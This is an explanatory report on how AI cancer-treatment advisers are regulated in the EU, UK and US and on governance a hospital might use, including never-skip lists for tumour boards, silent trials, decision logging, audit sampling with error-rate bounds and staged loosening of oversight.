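Few products that choose a cancer treatment seem to have been through this kind of assessment anywhere. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) found in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* that most AI radiotherapy products cleared by regulators do limited tasks, such as outlining organs on a scan or helping to plan the dose. A specialist can check an outline by looking at it, but checking a choice between surgery and radiotherapy is much harder.

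Great Britain still applies its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as the UK Government's *EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* confirms, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The British regulations derive from older EU directives, which let manufacturers certify much decision-support software themselves. The UK regulator has long planned to tighten these rules. While the old classification stands, an AI treatment adviser can probably reach hospitals in Great Britain with less independent scrutiny than it would face in the EU.

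### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, much treatment software is not legally a medical device, because Congress created an exemption in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding.

To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as genetic sequences. It must work from medical information such as test results, written reports and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for the advice, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The table shows how the FDA applies these conditions to cancer software.

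| What the software does | Status |
|---|---|
| Lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer type, using the diagnosis and biopsy result | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs, showing the clinical studies and the reasons for the ranking | Exempt |
| Matches a lung cancer patient's result on an authorised gene test to approved drugs | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
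| Recommends drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants | Device |
| Plans radiotherapy from CT or MRI scans | Device |

An adviser that reads the radiologist's report can therefore be exempt, while one that analyses the scan is a device. This distinction has some logic, because a doctor can follow reasoning from a written report more easily than she can check an analysis of pixels. But software that uses only reports can't detect when a report is wrong, and when a hospital bypasses its tumour board, no radiologist looks at the images again either.

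Software that recommends one specific treatment normally fails the third condition. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible for a patient with early disease and a clear guideline, but the man with the rectal tumour may have more than one appropriate option, and a tumour board would discuss whether he does.

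The FDA takes automation bias seriously in principle. It describes errors of both commission and omission, and it refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions because doctors would have no time to check the advice. Cancer treatment is rarely urgent in this sense, so the agency's examples assume a doctor with enough time and training to review the evidence. That assumption may not hold for a specialist with 60 patients on her list or a general surgeon without the necessary training.

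The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth condition by showing its sources and flagging missing information. If the software detected that the man's treatment history was empty, a flag could save him from a second course of pelvic radiotherapy. The CORA study suggests that showing sources is a less certain protection. An adviser could meet this condition and still be very persuasive when it was wrong.

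It is also unclear how an adviser built on a large language model could meet the condition. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the advice well enough for a doctor to judge whether the data represent her patients, and a company that licenses someone else's model usually can't do that. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that the guidance does not address, although the guidance does mention AI techniques, only as one of several methods that a developer might have to describe.

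If an adviser qualifies for the exemption, the FDA does not require a second doctor, let alone a tumour board, to see its recommendation.

### Why a general chatbot may escape

Under both EU and American law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. A company that offers a chatbot for general use, and does not promote it for choosing treatments, has probably not made a medical device, even if oncologists paste cases into it every day. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary of the FDA's recent guidance by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, stresses that intended use and marketing still matter. Many of the concordance studies tested general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so much of the published evidence on AI treatment advice is about products that no device regulator has assessed for this purpose.

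A chatbot could count as a medical device if its developer advertised it as a way to choose cancer treatment. The American exemption would not apply if the advertisement were aimed at patients, because it covers only software for health professionals. But a patient who puts off surgery after asking an ordinary chatbot has probably used a product outside these rules, and Covington notes that the FDA's 2026 revision added nothing on tools for patients.

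Software like the Ukrainian system, a treatment adviser built on a general model, has an obvious medical purpose. In the EU, whoever sold it would therefore be the manufacturer of a medical device, but the developer of the underlying model would not.

### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. That covers nearly all commercial treatment advisers, but probably not one that a hospital has lawfully made for its own use without a notified body, or a chatbot that is not a medical device.

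These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An adviser already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption may not last long for language-model advisers, since replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change.

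The main duty already in force for hospitals that use an adviser concerns staff training, and the July regulation weakened it. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. Even the original duty might have done little, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

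### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Human oversight here means that a person can, in practice, understand, question, override or stop an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the developer's duty to make this possible. The developer must enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

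Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that developers only have to enable awareness of the bias, not prevent it. A warning beside each treatment plan might be enough to comply, though nobody has shown that such warnings make cancer doctors better at rejecting wrong plans.

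They also argue that the duty falls partly on the wrong party. Automation bias depends on the software's design, which the developer controls, but also on how an organisation uses it. A developer can add a warning but can't reduce an oncologist's caseload. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that a doctor was biased towards the AI's answer usually requires knowing the right answer, and specialists would disagree about the right answer for many cancer patients.

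Laux and Ruschemeier quote an earlier opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people who trust AI more than their own judgement miss chances to refine their skills. The final wording of Article 14 does not address loss of skill.

The article also falls well short of requiring a tumour board. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. European lawmakers could have required a second reader for cancer treatment too, but the article leaves the number of people open for medical devices.

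The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out hospitals' own duties. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are relevant, and suspend use if it has reason to think following the instructions could put patients at risk. One qualified oncologist could satisfy the oversight requirement, so Article 26 would permit a hospital to bypass its tumour board. If the hospital gave her only one minute per plan, however, it would be harder to argue that she had the necessary support.

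The manufacturer's instructions could matter more than the oversight rules. If they required a tumour board to review every recommendation, a hospital that skipped the board would breach Article 26. Manufacturers have some reason to include this condition, because it would help them shift blame after an injury, but it would also make the product less attractive to hospitals without a board. Article 26 preserves hospitals' other duties under national law, so a French hospital would still need its board whatever the instructions allowed.

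Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Rectal cancer can return years after treatment, and by then the log of what the software recommended might be gone. The duty to tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them applies only to the separate list of sensitive uses, not to medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 may never fully apply to treatment advisers. The European Commission (2025) has proposed revising device law. According to Taylor Wessing, the revision would make the device rules the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. The UK Government expects the EU to adopt the revision in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year before the high-risk duties begin. Separately, the July regulation allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for devices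 if device law already protects patients equally well.

### Whether a signature is enough under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A choice of cancer treatment plainly affects patients that significantly. But a doctor nearly always signs the treatment plan, which makes it difficult to argue that the decision was based solely on automated processing.

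Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, explains that European data protection authorities expect human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone competent to change the decision. If an oncologist approves 60 AI treatment plans in an hour without opening any of the records, her signature should not take the cases outside Article 22, even though she has the competence and authority to change the plans.

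A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice supports this reading. SCHUFA, a German company, calculated credit scores that banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that the score could itself be a "decision", partly because a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. By the same reasoning, an AI's treatment plan could be the real decision if the doctor's approval was a formality. But van Kolfschooten considers the question unresolved for software that assists doctors, and expects the answer to depend on the case. The judgment concerned loans, and nobody seems to have tested the argument in court for cancer treatment.

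Proof would also be harder than it was for credit scores. If an oncologist's final plans match the software's 95% of the time, she may be approving the software's plans without checking them, or checking them carefully and finding that they are usually right. The hospital's records could show which, if they included the time she spent on each case or the plan she made before seeing the AI's.

Where Article 22 applies, a hospital can still make solely automated decisions using health data if the patient explicitly consents, or if a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. A patient who has consented can still demand human intervention, give his view and contest the decision. One doctor could provide the human intervention, so the right does not guarantee a board discussion. Van Kolfschooten also doubts that consent protects patients well, since they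 depend on their doctors and may have no option that doesn't involve AI. For the man with the rectal tumour, the right to human intervention would be most useful as a reason to ask who had read his records. Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

### Laws on AI prescribing

Most places allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so a doctor must normally sign off on an AI adviser's recommendation before it becomes treatment. Some American states now regulate this step directly. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, lets doctors use AI to recommend treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The law rules out treatment by software alone but requires only one doctor's review.

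Utah, by contrast, has approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The pilot began on 5 October 2026. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The same article reports that Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions.

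The pilot shows that a regulator can allow treatment without a doctor's visit while physicians still review prescriptions, but it covers only a short list of topical acne treatments, which differ greatly from cancer care. A patient can stop using an acne cream that irritates the skin, and it will usually be clear within weeks or months whether the cream works. Surgery for rectal cancer can't be undone, and a recurrence may take years to appear. By the time a hospital knew how its first 500 patients had fared, it could have treated thousands more on the same advice. Those 500 would also have many different cancers at different stages, so a reviewer might see only a few cases like this man's.

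Prescription renewals are a closer match. An AI could renew anti-sickness tablets or a long course of hormone treatment after a tumour board had settled the plan, and refer the patient back if anything changed. That would save oncologists some work without bypassing the board.

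## Governance structures proposed for hospitals

Where the law does not require tumour board discussion, a hospital can usually let one doctor treat a patient on AI advice. The hospital's own rules therefore largely determine whether a board still examines the cases that need it. Several professional bodies have published advice relevant to those rules, but nobody seems to have tested whether following it leads to fewer wrong cancer treatments.

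### What professional and health bodies propose

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has produced the most specific guidance for cancer doctors. *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (Wong, Verlingue and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of 20 experts, who worked through draft statements until they largely agreed. The experts distinguish tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background of a hospital's records. An AI treatment adviser is a tool for clinicians, and the experts want such tools to be systematically validated, transparent and continuously monitored.

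Software that selects which patients the board discusses would probably count as a background system. Miriam Koopman, one of the experts, stresses in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that clinicians need to know when their hospital uses such systems. But the panel, which finished its work in February 2025, covered only AI that assists people. It left AI that acts on its own to future guidance, according to The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice*. A program that removed patients from the board's list without human approval would arguably fall outside the guidance.

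The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published six broader principles in 2024 and updated them a year later. As The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology* summarises them, developers should take responsibility for their systems' decisions, and institutions should adopt policies that protect the autonomy of clinicians and patients, who should both know when AI is used in care. A hospital could accept all six principles and still have no rule about which patients its tumour board must discuss. ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, said the society's own AI, which searches its guidelines, was "not a clinical decision support tool", because it takes doctors to the relevant passage and leaves them to judge whether it applies.

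The World Health Organization's regulatory considerations cover risk classification, documentation and duties after deployment, according to *Organizational mechanisms in digital public health transformation*. Regulators and developers would do most of that work, so the considerations offer hospitals little help in deciding who may bypass the tumour board.

NHS England's streamlining guidance is much clearer about who must do what, although it dates from 2020 and concerns triage by people. The regional cancer alliance, the hospital's medical director and its lead cancer clinician must all sign off each standard of care before anyone uses it. Hospitals don't have to adopt streamlining, but those that do must set up an audit first. NHS England drew on a three-month evaluation with ten cancer alliances, so its proposals have had more testing than the others. However, its two case studies report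 shorter lists and time saved, but not outcomes for the patients who weren't discussed. The Royal College of Radiologists and other British professional bodies also called for nationally agreed protocols in their 2025 proposals, so that hospitals don't each have to write their own.

Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, propose seven minimum requirements for hospitals that use AI, each with someone responsible for it and a measure that an auditor can check. The requirements cover ownership, local testing, training, record-keeping, fairness between groups of patients, monitoring and incident reports. Only nine of the 41 sources in their review are empirical studies, and the team did not test the requirements in a hospital.

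At least one cancer centre has put a governance system into practice. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology*, Stetson, Choy and colleagues describe a year of running it at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York hospital whose doctors trained Watson. They say nobody had previously reported an effective governance model in oncology. Their experience is evidence that a large specialist centre can run such a system, but a small hospital with no AI staff might struggle.

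### The owner and the list of cases that never skip the board

Someone at the hospital has to be able to switch an AI treatment adviser off. Santangelo and colleagues want a register of every clinical AI tool, with a named clinical owner and a named technical owner for each. The clinical owner of a treatment adviser should probably be a senior member of the tumour board, since a manager would find it harder to recognise a dangerous recommendation. According to *AI-driven multi-omics integration in breast cancer*, a hospital should also decide in advance who reviews the output, who may override it, how staff document disagreements and how it audits decisions that turn out badly.

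A register only covers tools that the hospital knows about. Nearly 65% of American physicians use OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions from published sources, according to a company executive quoted by Gallagher. A doctor can consult it on a phone between patients. The hospital's rules should therefore apply to any AI advice that influences a treatment plan, whoever supplied the software.

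The most important document is a written list of cases that the board must always discuss. None of these bodies seems to have published one for AI, but the evidence suggests what belongs on it. Recurrent cancer is the clearest example. Bakir and colleagues point out that in the Athens study of gynaecological cancers, ChatGPT and the board disagreed most about surgery and drug treatment when ovarian or cervical cancer had come back. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan excluded recurrences and patients with other serious illnesses, so their results don't support letting either group skip the board. Rare tumours and uncertain pathology belong on the list too. NHS England's guidance adds patients whose treatment a genetic test is likely to change.

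A specialist should confirm that a cancer is early-stage before the patient skips the tumour board, because ChatGPT and the Athens board often disagreed about the stage of early endometrial cancers.

Staff should check the list against the original records rather than the software's summary, because if the software misses a course of radiotherapy, it will also miss that the patient belongs on the list. The simplest protection is for a nurse to ask every patient whether they have ever had radiotherapy, and where.

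A longer list of cases that must go to the board is safer but saves the board less time. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 survey, one respondent suggested that about 80% of cases could follow standard pathways, whereas Southport and Ormskirk Hospital expected its bladder protocol to remove only around 15% from discussion. A hospital new to AI advice would do better to start near the lower figure.

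Some developers would rather let the software refer difficult cases itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest requiring physician review in radiotherapy when the anatomy is high-risk or the software's confidence is low. Low confidence is a useful extra trigger, but it can't replace the list, because software can report high confidence even when the record is incomplete.

### Running the software silently first

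Before the software influences anyone's care, the hospital should run it silently. Staff compare its recommendations with the board's decisions, but nobody treating the patient sees the recommendations. Santangelo and colleagues propose testing the software on past local cases and then running a silent pilot, with the pass mark and withdrawal conditions fixed in advance. Southport and Ormskirk Hospital similarly ran its bladder protocol alongside the board for a while before staff relied on it.

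A silent trial needs many patients. HemaGuide's covered 64 in a month, and even if specialists had found no dangerous advice in those cases, the true rate could have been as high as 4.6%. A silent trial also can't show whether doctors would notice wrong advice, because they don't see the system's advice. The hospital would need to test that in a simulation with planted errors.

### Recording what people and software decided

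Once the software is in use, the treating doctor records her own plan before she sees the AI's, so the hospital can tell whether the advice changed it. If the plans differ, Santangelo and colleagues advise her to recheck the data and the patient, get a second human opinion if there is time, follow the course she can justify and write down why. Most cancer treatment can wait a few days, so the second opinion can come from the tumour board.

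*Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, which opposes letting language models bypass multidisciplinary teams, recommends recording the software version, the prompts, the sources the model retrieved, its uncertainty and any human override. The log should also show how long the doctor had the patient's records open, so that an auditor can tell whether the doctor considered the advice carefully before agreeing.

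Santangelo and colleagues suggest auditing overrides every six to twelve months but warn against using logs for indiscriminate surveillance of clinicians. If every override leads to an awkward conversation with a manager, doctors will probably override less often, even when doing so would protect a patient.

Version control matters because a developer can change the software without the hospital noticing. Santangelo and colleagues give the example of a tool for predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. The vendor updates it without telling the hospital, and the updated tool fails to identify a woman at high risk, so she does not receive preventive aspirin. Nobody can establish which version produced the error. Santangelo and colleagues want contracts to require vendors to give notice of updates, and they want hospitals to repeat their tests after each important update.

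For an adviser built on a general language model, that could mean several rounds of testing a year. Using a fixed set of perhaps 100 old cases, some with the wrong cancer stage or a course of radiotherapy missing from the record, would keep the cost down. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues for monitoring such models by capability. A hospital could, for example, test separately whether the adviser finds earlier treatments in a record and whether it chooses well once it has them. Protocols go out of date as well, and NHS England tells cancer alliances to review theirs every year, or sooner if best practice changes.

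Staff and patients also need a way to report errors without fear of punishment. But incident reports will miss much of the harm, because a patient whose cancer returns after three years has little reason to suspect the software. NHS England expects boards to monitor deaths within 30 days, which could reveal an operation on someone too frail to survive it, but not a choice of chemotherapy that let the cancer come back.

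### Disclosure and consent

Most patients seem willing to accept AI in their care if people stay involved. Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, surveyed 475 people online in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. When asked what would make AI more acceptable, 84% chose assurance that health professionals would stay involved, and 61% wanted a clear explanation of how it works. About 36% were unsure about AI assistance in their treatment or unwilling to accept it. Older people were the most willing to accept AI in diagnosis but the least likely to report understanding it, so a patient's agreement may not mean much unless somebody has explained what the software does.

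In the 2024 survey by Hantel and colleagues, just over 81% of oncologists thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions (*Study Shares Oncologists’ Views on Ethical Implications of AI in Cancer Care*, Applied Radiation Oncology, 2024). The live trial in Mainz, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, obtained informed consent even though the board decided before it saw the AI's advice.

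Santangelo and colleagues want doctors to tell patients whenever AI materially shapes a treatment option, and to let patients ask for a human-only assessment without being worse off. They do not think every background algorithm needs a signed form. Italian law already requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in care.

A patient probably cares less about the software than about whether specialists discussed his case. If the board did not discuss it, his doctor should tell him and offer a discussion. This could use up some of the time the hospital hoped to save. If a board skips 15 cases a week and 36% of those patients ask for a discussion, five or six cases go back on the list. The meeting would still be shorter than if the board discussed every case, and patients would have a choice.

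### Two patients

Suppose a hospital has adopted all of these rules. A 58-year-old woman has a 12 mm hormone-sensitive breast cancer with no sign of spread to the lymph nodes. A 70-year-old man's rectal cancer has come back in his pelvis three years after radiotherapy and surgery. The table shows who decides at each step.

| Step | Woman with early breast cancer | Man with recurrent rectal cancer |
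|---|---|---|
| Confirm the facts | Radiologist, pathologist and surgeon | The same, plus a radiation oncologist who obtains the earlier dose and treated area |
| Decide whether the case skips the board | Triage group, using the protocol | Nobody, because the list sends every recurrence to the board |
| Make the first plan | Surgeon | Board |
| Consider the AI's advice | Surgeon | Board, after agreeing on its own plan |
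| Settle a disagreement with the AI | Board | Board |
| Choose the treatment | The woman and her surgeon | The man and his treating doctor |
| Check the decision later | Board, if the audit sample includes her | Clinical owner, if the AI's advice changed the plan |

The woman's surgeon plans to remove the lump and test the nearest lymph nodes, and the AI recommends the same. The board lists her case without discussing it. Her surgeon tells her this and offers to have the board discuss it, but she declines. If the pathologist later finds cancer in the lymph nodes, she no longer fits the protocol, and the board discusses what should follow the operation.

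The man's treatment depends on how much radiation his pelvis has already received. If the hospital that treated him hasn't sent the dose, the chair of the board decides whether to wait for it. The software isn't used to judge whether the record is complete. Once the board has a plan, the AI may still help, perhaps by identifying a clinical trial or, as happened in Mainz, a scan finding that nobody had followed up. The choice may be between a very large operation and treatment that only controls symptoms, so a nurse who knows what the man wants should be at the meeting.

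### Auditing the cases that skip

The board should regularly review a random sample of the cases it did not discuss. Reviewers should work from the original records and make their own plan before they see the AI's. Suppose they find no serious error in 300 cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

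(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error is roughly 3/n. After 300 such cases, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. A board that skips 15 cases a week skips 780 a year, so a 1% error rate would mean about eight patients a year with a seriously wrong plan.

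If the board reviewed three of its 15 skipped cases each week, it would need nearly two years to review 300, and the developer would probably have replaced the software by then. Hospitals that use the same version could pool their samples, or the board could review every skipped case for the first 20 weeks, though this would take up much of the time saved by skipping them.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the true rate could be about 2%. When the records lack a letter about an earlier course of radiotherapy, the reviewers may miss that treatment, just as the software did.

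An average error rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 1% of the skipped patients have a rare type of tumour that the triage group mistook for a common one, and the software gives 30% of them a dangerous plan. The overall error rate is 0.3%, and there is a 41% chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors. The sample would include about three of these patients. With no errors among three patients, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 63%, so the audit could not rule out the 30% rate.

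A larger sample would not solve this, because only about eight such patients a year bypass the board, and collecting 300 cases would take nearly 40 years. This is the best reason to require that the board discuss every rare tumour, and to have a pathologist who specialises in that type of cancer confirm the diagnosis. If the hospital lets any rare group bypass the board, the board should review every case in that group afterwards.

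The audit also needs a comparison, because human triage groups make mistakes too, as do boards that spend two minutes on a case. A hospital with an AI adviser could audit a mix of cases that the board did and did not discuss, as NHS England's quarterly review does. It could also hide from the reviewers how each plan was made.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A hospital could begin with close supervision and relax it as the evidence grows. Utah's acne pilot does this, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). It starts with approval of every prescription, switches to reviewing prescriptions afterwards once it reaches 100 patients, and reviews weekly samples after 500. If the reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500.

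Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission also lasts only 12 months and is not an endorsement by the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists the acne pilot as one of three new pilots in the state. The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and none of the three involves choosing cancer treatment.

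For a tumour board, the first stage could keep every discussion and add the AI's advice afterwards. In the second stage, suitable patients would skip the discussion, but a specialist would review each plan before treatment began, because a review after an operation would come too late. In the third stage, the hospital would review only a sample of plans.

The count should start again for each type of cancer. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, seems to work this way. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a different scheme, in which 250 patients are checked in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If a hospital pooled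 all its cancers, 500 good plans for early breast cancer could loosen the rules for sarcoma. With separate counts, a rare cancer might never leave the first stage, which would be the right result.

Reviewing a small weekly sample also detects new problems slowly. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors to 2% and the board reviews five skipped cases a week. The board would have about a 10% chance of finding an error each week, so finding the first would take around ten weeks on average. By then, about three of its patients would have received a seriously wrong plan. The software should therefore return to an earlier stage after an important update. *From principles to practice* similarly recommends periodically reviewing whether an AI tool's authority is still appropriate, as well as whether it performs well.

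### Regular work without AI and a rule for stopping

Doctors who record a plan before seeing the AI's get some unaided practice with every patient, but they may try less hard if they know the software will check their work. A hospital could add one meeting a month at which the board sees the AI's advice only after recording all its decisions. The board could still change a plan the same day, so no patient would lose the benefit of the advice. No evidence yet shows how much unaided practice is enough to maintain skill. The Polish endoscopists regularly worked without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway, though the software may not have been the reason.

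Trainees need more than this. NHS England suggests including them in triage and holding a quarterly "learning" meeting to discuss a sample of listed cases. Both measures would cost little and would let trainees hear specialists argue about routine cases that now bypass the board.

The hospital should write its rule for stopping before the software goes live, while nobody depends on it. A rule that required stopping after a single serious error would halt software with an error rate of only 0.3% in 59% of samples of 300. A better rule might be to investigate every serious error and stop letting patients skip the tumour board after two errors in 300. That rule would stop software with a 2% error rate about 98% of the time and software with a 0.3% rate about 23% of the time. Some events should trigger a stop at once, such as a software update without notice or the discovery that a patient on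 the never-skip list had skipped the board.

A hospital can stop using an AI treatment adviser only if its tumour board has the capacity to take the cases back. If managers have shortened the board's meetings and given its specialists other work, the clinician responsible for the software may hesitate to switch it off, even when the evidence for doing so is clear.

### When the reviewer becomes a formality

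The main objection to all of these arrangements is that they rely on people who may approve whatever the software proposes. Santangelo and colleagues argue that human control is meaningful only if the reviewer has competence, time, information, authority and a workable alternative. Colliver and colleagues add that a doctor who can't see how a system reached its recommendation can only rubber-stamp or reject it.

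The objection is well founded, and a written policy can't resolve it. If a doctor needs ten minutes to read a patient's records and check a plan, reviewing 15 cases that skip the board takes two and a half hours a week. If the hospital sets aside only half an hour, the review becomes a formality, whatever the rules require. The adviser may still save time overall, since a board of 15 people spending three minutes on a case uses 45 minutes of staff time, but it saves less than one might expect from software that takes two minutes.

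Hospitals can measure whether reviewers are checking. The clinical owner could occasionally add an invented case to the queue, with a wrong stage or a missed contraindication, and remove it before anyone acted on it. If the reviewer caught only two of 20 such errors, the hospital would know that its safeguard did not work. Staff might resent the test, so hospitals would do best to announce it in advance and use the results to change workloads, not to punish individuals.

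Some of the safeguards also depend less on one person's vigilance. If a tired doctor approves a poor plan for a recurrent cancer, the never-skip list, if it works, still sends the case to the board. Random audits can catch some of what the first reviewer missed. These protections weaken if the same few people do the triage, reviews and audits, as they might in a small hospital.

### Hospitals without specialists

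Strict rules could do harm in places that have no tumour board. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) describes a case that experts discussed at a conference. A 34-year-old woman from Haiphong, Vietnam, had cancer low in the rectum and suspicious lymph nodes. Her doctors advised her to transfer to a cancer centre in Hanoi, but she refused because she wanted to stay near her two young children. If a rule had banned the use of AI advice without a full board, her local doctors would have had neither a board nor AI advice.

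Her case also shows that the advice is limited by the pathology report it is based on. A revised report found that her tumour could not repair certain errors in its DNA, which made immunotherapy an option. Software working from the first report would probably have recommended something else, however good its reasoning. She needed a specialist to re-examine the tissue at least as much as she needed a treatment adviser.

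A small hospital could send the scans, slides and records to a regional board and take part by video, without the patient travelling. AI could prepare the case and, for simpler cancers, advise the local doctor directly. The regional centre could own the software, keep the list of cases that must go to its board and run the audit, so the small hospital would not need an AI committee. For surgery or radiotherapy, at least one specialist in that treatment should see the plan first. Poor equipment may be an obstacle even in rich countries. In a British survey, 34% of respondents reported problems with technology, and one complained that people who joined meetings online could hardly hear.

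If even a remote specialist is unavailable, a local doctor should still be free to use an AI adviser, provided she records its advice and tells the patient that no board has seen the case. Otherwise the patient would have only the doctor's unaided judgement. This reasoning doesn't justify skipping the board at a hospital that has a working one, because patients there would lose a discussion they could have had.
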